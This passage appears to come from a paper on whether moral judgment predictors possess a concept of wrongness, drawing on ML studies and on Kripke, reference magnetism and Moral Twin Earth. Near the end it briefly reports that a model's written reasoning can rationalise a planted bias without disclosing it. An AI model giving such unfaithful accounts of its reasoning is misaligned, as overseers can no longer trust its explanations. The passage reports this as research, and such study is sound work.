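If large models did reach the same verdicts, they might share a concept or an error. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can acquire the same prejudices and the same tendency to condemn acts described in ugly words. When reward models trained on the same preferences all overvalued lists, combining them did not help. Agreement between models trained on different text is better evidence of a shared concept, but it can still come from a bias common to all such networks. Removing an apology from a description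 of cruelty can expose such an error, but only with a human judgment that the apology should not matter, which agreement between models cannot supply.

### Training models to differ and then choosing

Ordinary retraining may keep finding the same rule while others go unnoticed. Developers can search for the others deliberately. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several models together, requiring each to fit the labels but penalising any two that respond to the same features. The penalty for models f1 and f2 on input x is:

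penalty = cos²(∇f1(x), ∇f2(x))

The gradient ∇f(x) describes how the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. If one model responds only to harm and the other only to consent, their gradients are at right angles and the penalty is 0. If both respond only to harm, the penalty is 1.

Models could also satisfy this requirement by reacting differently to meaningless changes, such as isolated altered pixels in a photograph. A second penalty therefore discourages sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural data. Teney and colleagues applied the method to images. In one example, three models gave the same answer when asked whether a man was wearing glasses but relied on different parts of the picture. Some of the models they trained did better on out-of-distribution images than models trained in the ordinary way.

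The method produces candidates but does not identify the right one. Teney and colleagues state that developers must supply a way to choose, such as labelled out-of-distribution cases or expert knowledge, and argue that scaling up data and architectures cannot replace it. Related methods train two models to disagree as much as possible on out-of-distribution cases. One of them, *Diversify and Disambiguate* by Lee and colleagues, first produces varied models and then chooses between them.

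This approach could greatly reduce the labelling needed for moral judgment. Suppose two predictors match on every ETHICS story but give opposite verdicts on certain hospital cases. If each new label has a 90% chance of favouring the intended rule, the majority of five labels on those cases would pick that rule 99% of the time. Labelling thousands more ordinary stories would not help developers choose between the predictors. On a question that splits people 55 to 45, developers would need about 270 votes to have a 95% chance of identifying the majority's rule, and they would still have to decide whether the majority should settle the matter. Delphi+ also used extra labels, but its developers did not choose them to distinguish between two models.

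Finding two such predictors would not prove that the ordinary pipeline is underspecified, since ordinary training might never produce one of them. But if developers tried and failed to train an accurate predictor that excuses mercy killing, ordinary training would be unlikely to produce one by accident.

### Reconciling models that disagree

Developers who already have several conflicting models can instead edit the models' predictions until they agree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) builds on the fact that two conflicting probabilities cannot both be accurate. If one model gives a group of cases a 90% probability of being morally wrong and another gives it 30%, at least one is off by 30 points or more, whatever the true share of wrong cases is.

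Their pairwise method works in five steps:

1. It finds the two models that disagree most on a set of labelled validation cases.
2. It collects the cases on which one model's probability is higher than the other's by more than a chosen margin.
3. It uses the labels to determine which model does worse on those cases.
4. It moves that model's predictions toward the labels and toward the average of all the models.
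5. It applies the same correction to new cases where the two models disagree in the same direction.

Repeating these steps often brought disagreement close to zero, while accuracy remained competitive. The last step is risky for moral cases. Suppose a harm model and a consent model disagree about boxing, and the labels match the consent model. The procedure would then also move the harm model toward predicting that the lethal injection is excusable, because the two models disagree about it in the same direction. Labels about sport would make the models agree about mercy killing, even though someone can accept that consent excuses a broken nose without accepting that it excuses a killing.

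The pairwise method also misses errors that all the models share, because these cause no disagreement. Haghighat and colleagues add a second method that finds validation cases similar to each new case and corrects any model that consistently errs in one direction on them. This can expose a shared error, but only if someone has labelled similar cases.

A third method treats a label as an outlier when the models' average prediction strongly contradicts it. It reverses such labels in the training data and replaces them with the models' average in the validation data. This makes sense if the label is a mistake, but in moral data it might belong to the rare case that distinguishes two rules. If every model had learned to excuse people who sound sorry, a correct label of "wrong" on a cruel act by someone remorseful could look like an outlier, and reversing it would remove evidence against the shared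 error.

### More consistent verdicts without better judgment

A model can also become more consistent with itself without becoming more accurate. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to argue about moral dilemmas, hoping that better arguments would lead to better judgments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties as encoded. For each dilemma and each of five ethical theories, the model wrote eight arguments, compared them in pairs and was rewarded for those it judged best.

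The trained model gave firmer verdicts. On ambiguous scenarios from another dataset, reversing the order of the options had changed the original model's choice 14.3% of the time, and this fell to 6.6%. Other measures did not improve:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
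| Picks the correct moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may use the premise in the user's prompt because it is the easiest one available. They trained each version only once, but two variants of the training both made the model's choices steadier without improving its judgment. The model also became less consistent as a judge of arguments. When the researchers reversed the order of paired human-written arguments, its preference changed 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training.

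## What divergence shows about having a moral concept

Consistent verdicts do not prove that a model has the concept of moral wrongness, but opposite verdicts might seem to prove that some model lacks it. Suppose two predictors, A and B, have the same held-out accuracy. A has learned that killing a person is wrong, and B has learned that killing a person who wants to live is wrong. Both receive the case of the healthy man who, drunk and heartbroken, begs a friend to kill him, and the friend does. An argument from their verdicts might go like this:

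1. A and B match on the held-out cases.
2. On the new case, A outputs "wrong" and B outputs "not wrong".
3. The concept of moral wrongness settles that case.
4. A model that has the concept gives the right verdict, unless it makes an error in applying it.
5. So at most one of the two models applied the concept correctly, and any model that did not either lacks the concept or made an error.

This conclusion follows, but it doesn't even imply that A has the concept. A's rule also condemns killing an attacker in self-defence, which most people consider acceptable, so A may have reached the right verdict about the heartbroken man by following a bad rule. The reasoning doesn't depend on the models' equal accuracy, since two models with very different scores could also give opposite verdicts. Equal accuracy matters only because it explains why nobody could have predicted the split from the scores.

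A stronger version of the argument adds two steps:

6. Training favoured neither A's rule nor B's.
7. So neither model has the concept.

The claim that training favoured neither rule needs its own evidence, because a network's inductive bias may favour one even when the labels do not. Even if retrained copies split evenly between the two rules, it would not follow that neither model has the concept. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that a model has a concept only if its training would reliably have led to it. The first five steps do not support this premise.

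### Errors, borderline cases and luck

A wrong verdict may be a slip. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, the use of that capacity on one occasion. One failed test does not prove that a capacity is absent. For example, a model may assign the highest probability to the right answer but be unable to give it in the format a test requires. Delphi's "neutral" verdict on one wording of a query about genocide looks like a slip, because Delphi condemned two paraphrases of the same query.

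B's verdict would be a systematic mistake rather than a slip if B gave it in every wording and excused hundreds of other killings that the victim had asked for. Even then, B could still have the concept. Most people would say that a person who sincerely believes that consent excuses any killing has a mistaken view of what is wrong. They have grounds for saying this because the person uses "wrong" much as they do, by feeling guilty about acts they call wrong, blaming others for them and sometimes changing their mind in an argument. A predictor does none of these things. Its verdicts are nearly all the evidence there is, so it is much harder to tell whether it has a mistaken view of wrongness or some other concept.

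The premise that the concept settles the case is plausible for the heartbroken man but doubtful for the dying man in constant pain. Even a determinate concept can have borderline cases. Two people who know what "bald" means may classify the same thinning head differently. If mercy killing is a borderline case of wrongness, A and B could give opposite verdicts on it even though both have the concept. If one then gave a 97% probability of "wrong" and the other gave 3%, the error would be overconfidence.

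A survey can settle what people would call wrong, which is what a moral judgment predictor is supposed to output, but not what is wrong, because a majority can be mistaken. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and so would not be competent at mathematics. A perfect predictor of moral verdicts could likewise lack the concept of wrongness, and a model that had the concept could score badly because it disagreed with the people surveyed.

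People with much the same teachers also diverge. Two sisters who grew up in the same house may disagree about mercy killing, and few people would conclude that neither has the concept of wrongness. Their disagreement seems to require that they share it. If each meant something different by "wrong", both could be right and they would have nothing to argue about. The comparison is imperfect, because two training runs can use exactly the same labels, while sisters never have identical experiences. But even if the sisters had heard the same things all their lives, their disagreement would still be about whether mercy killing is wrong.

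Luck in acquiring a concept also doesn't show that the learner lacks it. Suppose two children learn the word "fish" from a picture book with no whales in it. One happens to visit a museum where a guide explains that whales are mammals, while the other still calls whales fish. The first child was lucky, but has a better grasp of the concept. A random seed could make a similar difference between two predictors.

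Luck matters more to whether a model should be trusted than to whether it has a moral concept. Suppose 60 retrained models split 30 to 30 on cases like the heartbroken man. Someone who knows this and picks one at random has no good reason to rely on its verdict, even if it happens to have the right concept. The stronger argument is a reasonable case against relying on either model without further tests, but it does not support its conclusion about concepts.

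### Three separate claims

The stronger argument is tempting partly because it is easy to move between three claims without noticing. They are about evidence, about causes and about what constitutes having a concept:

| Claim | What would support it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential: accuracy does not reveal which rule a model learned | Two rules that fit the held-out cases equally well | Every training run learns the same rule |
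| Causal: training did not settle which rule the model would learn | Retrained models that follow different rules | Each model follows one definite rule |
| Constitutive: there is no fact about which concept the model has | An argument about what gives a model's outputs their content | Every training run gives the same verdicts |

Divergence between retrained models is good evidence for the causal claim. It does not directly support the constitutive claim, because each trained network behaves in a definite way. After training, the parameters θ no longer change, and the network computes a function:

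p = f_θ(x)

For any description x that it can take in, the network returns one probability p that the act is wrong. A general-purpose model that samples its words at random instead has a definite distribution of answers. Divergence means only that A's function and B's function have different values for the same x, and both values can still be definite.

A model can give definite outputs without having a determinate concept. A network with random parameters returns a probability for every description, but nobody would say it has a concept of wrongness. Models also classify descriptions of cases rather than the cases themselves, so their outputs can change with the wording. If a model outputs "wrong" when the man "begs" and "not wrong" when he "pleads", each output is definite, but the model has no single verdict on what the friend did. This instability is better evidence for the constitutive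 claim than disagreement between two models that are each consistent across wordings.

### Whether one model ranks wrongs consistently

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) looked for a definite structure within individual models. The researchers showed five models pairs of short stories and asked which described the morally worse act. The stories covered seven categories of wrong, including physical harm, disloyalty and violations of sanctity. They used six sets of stories of decreasing severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each choice from the model's first output token, so they did not need to repeat the questions.

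The test was for transitivity. If a model treats x as at least as wrong as y, and y as at least as wrong as z, it should treat x as at least as wrong as z. When this fails, no assignment of numbers to the acts can represent how wrong the model treats them as being. Because the choices were probabilities, Wasson and colleagues tested three versions of the requirement:

| Requirement | Sets of choices that met it |
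|---|---|
| One ranking, which the model follows at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, which the model follows at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Choices that a mixture of several consistent rankings could produce | 13 of 60 |

The first row shows considerable structure, though Wasson and colleagues stress how often the models failed. Seven categories make 21 pairs. If a model's preference in each pair were random, the 21 preferences would form a consistent ranking only 0.24% of the time (7!/2^21). The models' preferences formed one 60% of the time.

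However, reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and story set. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven categories in the original order and as the second least bad in the reversed order, and 18 of the 21 comparisons between categories flipped. A tendency to favour whichever option comes first could cause such a reversal. If the pairs always listed the categories in the same sequence, that tendency could even look like a moral ranking.

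When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models suddenly had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. The averaged rankings matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. An invented example shows how averaging can do this:

| | x worse than y | y worse than z | x worse than z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 40% | none (x beats y, y beats z, z beats x) |
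| Second set | 40% | 45% | 90% | none (y beats x, x beats z, z beats y) |
| Average | 65% | 52.5% | 65% | x, then y, then z |

Averaging the verdicts of retrained predictors could produce the same illusion, a tidy moral outlook that none of them has.

Wasson and colleagues treat transitivity as necessary for weighing moral values but not sufficient, since a process with no moral content could also produce a consistent ranking. Transitivity may not be necessary for having the concept of wrongness, however. A person can know that theft and disloyalty are both wrong without a settled view of which is worse, and people's moral choices also shift with framing and order. The models also answered with their reasoning modes off, and might have been more consistent with them on. Still, the failures of transitivity show that a question such as "Does Grok treat physical harm as worse than disloyalty?"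 can lack an answer even when only one model is considered.

### Kripke's objections to dispositions

One answer to the constitutive claim is that a model's concept consists of its dispositions, so A's concept covers whatever A would classify as wrong. Kripke considered the same theory of what people mean by "plus". He objected that a person's dispositions are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes.

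The objection from finitude is that some numbers are too large for anyone to take in, so a speaker has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can therefore redefine "quus" to match addition wherever the speaker has a disposition and to differ beyond that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Simon Blackburn's reply that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although nobody can get it there, and that a speaker's dispositions might likewise extend to unreachable numbers. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass would be the same object on Alpha Centauri, while a person who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain, the person could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this does not give them the potential to be world champion now.

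Networks are finite too. One that accepts up to 512 word fragments from a vocabulary of 30,000 can receive roughly 10^2,292 different inputs. But the case of the heartbroken man takes one paragraph, and A and B are each disposed to respond to it in a definite way. The finitude objection therefore doesn't apply to the case they disagree on, though it would apply to a case too long to enter, such as a complete record of a war.

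Some networks can also process longer inputs with the same parameters, so engineers can test how they are disposed to behave beyond the familiar range. In the addition experiments that Barman and colleagues describe, accuracy collapsed on longer numbers, so the models had definite dispositions beyond that range, but not dispositions to add.

The objection from error applies here with little change. If Delphi's concept of wrongness is whatever it classifies as wrong, then its verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" was correct by its own standard, and its concept has an exception for that phrase. Calling the verdict a mistake requires a standard other than the model's outputs.

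Jared Warren has proposed a test for whether a person means addition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, the test counts only answers given in normal situations, when the speaker is sober, rested and clear-headed. The speaker means addition if the share of those answers that differ from the sum tends toward zero as the number of questions grows. A version for predictors might count only short, plainly worded descriptions and take the majority verdict over many paraphrases. That would classify Delphi's odd verdict as an error, because Delphi gave the opposite verdict on the paraphrases.

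Warren's proposal would not help with B. The Encyclopedia objects that a speaker who reliably gives the sum may mean addition and be right, or may mean some function like quus and be reliably wrong. Similarly, B's verdicts may be about wrongness and mistaken on consent, or about something else and correct. Their consistency fits both descriptions, even under the best conditions.

The engineers built the predictor to match human labels, which gives them a standard of error that Kripke's speaker lacks. By that standard, B is wrong about the heartbroken man if nearly everyone would call the killing wrong. But the standard comes from what the engineers wanted, so failing it doesn't show that B has a moral concept. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high is also wrong by its maker's standard, even though it has no concept of temperature.

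Kripke's challenge applies to anything that has content, including human thought, so it gives no special reason to doubt machines. Kripke calls the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". Anyone who uses the challenge to deny that a predictor has a determinate concept has to explain why people's concepts are any more determinate.

### What three accounts of content imply

Whether A and B share a concept depends partly on what gives a concept its content, and philosophers disagree about that.

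The simplest dispositional account treats every stable difference in verdicts as a difference in meaning. On this account, A and B have different concepts because they would sort killings differently in good conditions. Each concept is definite, and at most one of them is the concept of wrongness. Henry Jackman defends a holistic version, on which all of a speaker's dispositions together determine what each of their words means. This version allows two models to share a concept while differing on a few cases.

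A thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons shows why that consequence is hard to accept. The people of Moral Twin Earth use "wrong" to guide their actions and to blame one another, just as people on Earth do, but their verdicts follow a different moral theory. A visitor from Earth who argued with them about a killing would seem to be disagreeing with them rather than talking about something else. In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen (2018) discusses the case as an objection to causal theories, on which a moral word refers to whatever regulates its use in the right way. Väyrynen replies that Richard Boyd's causal theory, the original target, was never vulnerable to the objection because it includes an epistemic constraint on reference.

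On a causal theory of reference, A and B might have the same subject matter. Human labels regulated the training of both, so both might refer to what the labellers call wrong, or to wrongness itself if that is what regulates the labellers' verdicts. B would then be mistaken about the heartbroken man.

David Lewis proposed another way to secure a common reference, known as reference magnetism. On this view, a word refers to the most natural property that fits its use well enough, where a natural property is one whose instances really resemble each other. Lewis thought this answered Kripke's sceptic, because instances of adding are alike in a way that instances of quadding are not. As he puts it in a passage quoted in the Encyclopedia, "quadding is worse by a disjunction". By the same reasoning, if a predictor fitted "quong", the rule that condemns only familiar kinds of wrong, its label "wrong"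 might still refer to wrongness, and its outputs about unfamiliar atrocities would then be mistaken.

Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, applied this idea to moral words. If wrongness is a natural enough property, people on Earth and Moral Twin Earth can both refer to it despite their different verdicts. A and B might then refer to it too, and at least one of them would be wrong about the heartbroken man. Naturalness is supposed to affect what a network's verdicts are about, whereas a simplicity bias in training affects which verdicts it gives.

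The moral version makes the substantial assumption that wrongness is natural in the relevant sense. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness could cover both ordinary properties and mathematical functions such as addition. Predictors raise a further difficulty, because "what these labellers would condemn" is a less natural property than wrongness but fits the training much better. A defender of the account would have to say how large a difference in fit can be outweighed by naturalness.

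Interpretationists hold that a subject's words and thoughts have whatever content the best overall interpretation of the subject gives them. Lewis's view is often read this way, with naturalness as one of the constraints on interpretation. *Normative Reference Magnets* (Williams 2018) also uses interpretation, but to explain without reference magnetism why "wrong" keeps its reference across communities. Williams combines assumptions about what is actually right and wrong with a "substantive" form of radical interpretation, which tries to make a subject's attitudes reasonable and not merely coherent.

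A pure predictor receives a paragraph and returns a number, which gives an interpreter little evidence. The best interpretation may be that it estimates labels and has no moral concept. A general-purpose model that gives advice, explains it and acts on it provides much more evidence. Two such models could disagree about mercy killing and still both count as thinking about wrongness, as the two sisters do.

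| Account | What fixes the content of "wrong" | What follows if A and B stably disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Simple dispositional | The verdicts the model would give in good conditions | They have different concepts |
| Interpretationist | The interpretation that makes best sense of the model as a whole | They may share a concept, differ in concept or have none |
| Reference magnetism | Use, together with the naturalness of the candidate properties | They may both refer to wrongness, with at least one in error |

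None of the three views supports the inference from "training favoured neither rule" to "neither model has the concept". An interpretationist may deny that either predictor has the concept, but because predictors do so little. That reason would apply equally if every retrained copy agreed.

Even if a hospital knew exactly which concepts models A and B had, it would still have to decide which model's verdicts to use. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises a similar question about a hypothetical person who has both ordinary normative knowledge and its Twin Earth counterpart, and must decide which to consult when choosing what to do.

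### Facsimiles of moral reasoning

Right verdicts can be as misleading as wrong ones about whether a model has a moral concept. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (producing appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). One obstacle to testing competence is what they call the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the difficulty of assessing whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

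According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning "while lacking stable underlying commitments". Lacking commitments is different from being hard to assess, because a model could have stable commitments that nobody has yet found a way to detect.

Joshua May, one of the paper's co-authors, explains the proposed tests in UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service. Evaluators should use cases that are new to the models, such as one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They should also vary each case in ways that matter morally and in ways that do not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, whereas telling the lie on a Tuesday instead of a Monday makes no difference. May does not think current systems are morally competent but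 says that future ones might be.

Researchers would learn more about A and B from these tests than from a few more held-out stories. If B's verdict changes when the heartbroken man stops begging but not when the day of the week changes, B is responding to consent, though it may still give consent the wrong weight.

### Testing reasons as well as verdicts

Researchers can use a model's reasons to tell two rules apart even in cases where both rules give the same verdict. Stealing a bicycle is wrong under both the harm rule and the consent rule, but a model's explanation would be the owner's loss under the harm rule and the lack of permission under the consent rule.

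Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, found that the field has concentrated on verdicts instead. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models:

| What the papers did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Tested verdicts | 68 |
| Compared them with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked for justifications | 33 |
| Assessed consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
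| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Assessed whether verdicts were reasonable, whatever the reference answer | 10 |
| Tested whether the justifications really grounded the verdicts | 0 |

Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so evaluators should check whether a model's verdicts stay within an acceptable range rather than look for a single correct answer. Evaluators should also check whether the model can justify its verdicts, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are reasonable. By this standard, A and B could both pass in the dying man's case, since thoughtful people take each side, but B would probably fail in the heartbroken man's case.

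Kilov and colleagues tried out a test of this kind. They asked six models and a group of people without philosophical training to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. About 590 assessors then compared pairs of answers on each of the five tasks. The researchers converted the comparisons into a score β for each model, with the human answers at zero, so that:

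probability of beating the human answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

On 12 cases from published work, no model's answers were significantly worse than the human answers on any task. For identifying relevant features, GPT-4o scored 0.33 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14, which correspond to beating the human answer about 58% and 53% of the time, respectively.

The second experiment used 12 new cases, which included irrelevant details and avoided loaded words such as "steal". Claude's score for identifying relevant features fell to −0.35, or 41%. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek also did significantly worse than the human answers, but the other three models did not. Professional philosophers did not do significantly better than the untrained group on any task.

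Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard test cases spare the models much of the moral reasoning by pointing out what matters. That is plausible, but the second experiment changed several things at once. The cases were unfamiliar as well as untidy, and most of the assessors were British instead of North American. In both experiments, the researchers picked the best human answer for each case but used each model's first answer, which favoured the humans. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

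A more recent paper by one of the same researchers, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), is more optimistic. It re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark that scores a model's moral analysis against lists of points written by experts. Three leading models had scored 68% to 72% with their ordinary answers, but when asked to write such lists, they covered 84% to 89% of the experts' points. Rewriting the 44% of the experts' points that broke the benchmark's own rules raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9% to 89.3%.

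Knowing which considerations are relevant is different from judging by them. Llama-3.2-3B's lists covered 81% of the experts' points, almost as many as the leading models' lists. But in Shaw and colleagues' tests, irrelevant passages about smells and picnics strongly swayed its choices. Zhu and Lazar say their results do not settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

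Stated reasons may also be poor evidence of what produced a verdict. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model's written reasoning can rationalise a bias that researchers have planted, without mentioning that bias. MINT Lab's overview *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study by Samway and colleagues of more than 50 models on 640 versions of the trolley problem. The models appealed more to duties when reasoning before a verdict, and more to consequences when explaining it afterwards. The later explanations therefore can't simply be reports of the earlier reasoning.

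*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* proposes to challenge each step of a model's argument, on the theory that a model that only imitates moral reasoning should fail to defend its inferences. But a model trained on enough debates might withstand this questioning, and an honest person with sound moral judgment might not.

A more direct check would change the consideration given as the reason in the model's output. If the output is that taking the bicycle was wrong because the owner had not agreed, researchers could add that the owner had lent it, which should reverse the verdict. They could then restore the lack of permission and add that the owner had three other bicycles and never missed this one, which should leave the original verdict in place. Over a few hundred cases, the verdict should change much more often when the stated reason changes than when another consideration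 does. The fine-tuned BERT models output no reasons, so researchers would have to vary each consideration in turn and infer the reason from the verdicts.

### Whether agreement would prove possession

If retrained copies of a predictor agreed about every new case, their agreement would be evidence against the causal claim. It would not prove that they have the concept of wrongness, because they could all be making the same error.

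MINT Lab summarises the difficulty in a line from its research plan: "It's easier to show incompetence than prove competence." Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that retrained models agree on 95% of clear new cases if they have the concept, and on 60% if they have only learned a superficial cue. Bayes' theorem then gives the change in the odds that they have the concept:

after one agreement: 0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6 times the earlier odds

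after one disagreement: 0.05 / 0.40 ≈ 0.13 times the earlier odds

One disagreement would therefore outweigh about four agreements. A long run of agreements would raise the odds a great deal if they were independent, but a cue that works for one story about cruelty will usually work for the next.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence that they have the moral concept in cases where the likely cues would lead to the opposite verdict. Examples include cheerful descriptions of cruelty and gruesome descriptions of life-saving surgery. If models that share a superficial cue would get only 5% of such cases right and models with the concept would get 95%, a single right verdict would multiply the odds that the models have the concept rather than the cue by 19. Researchers can design such cases only for cues they have thought of.
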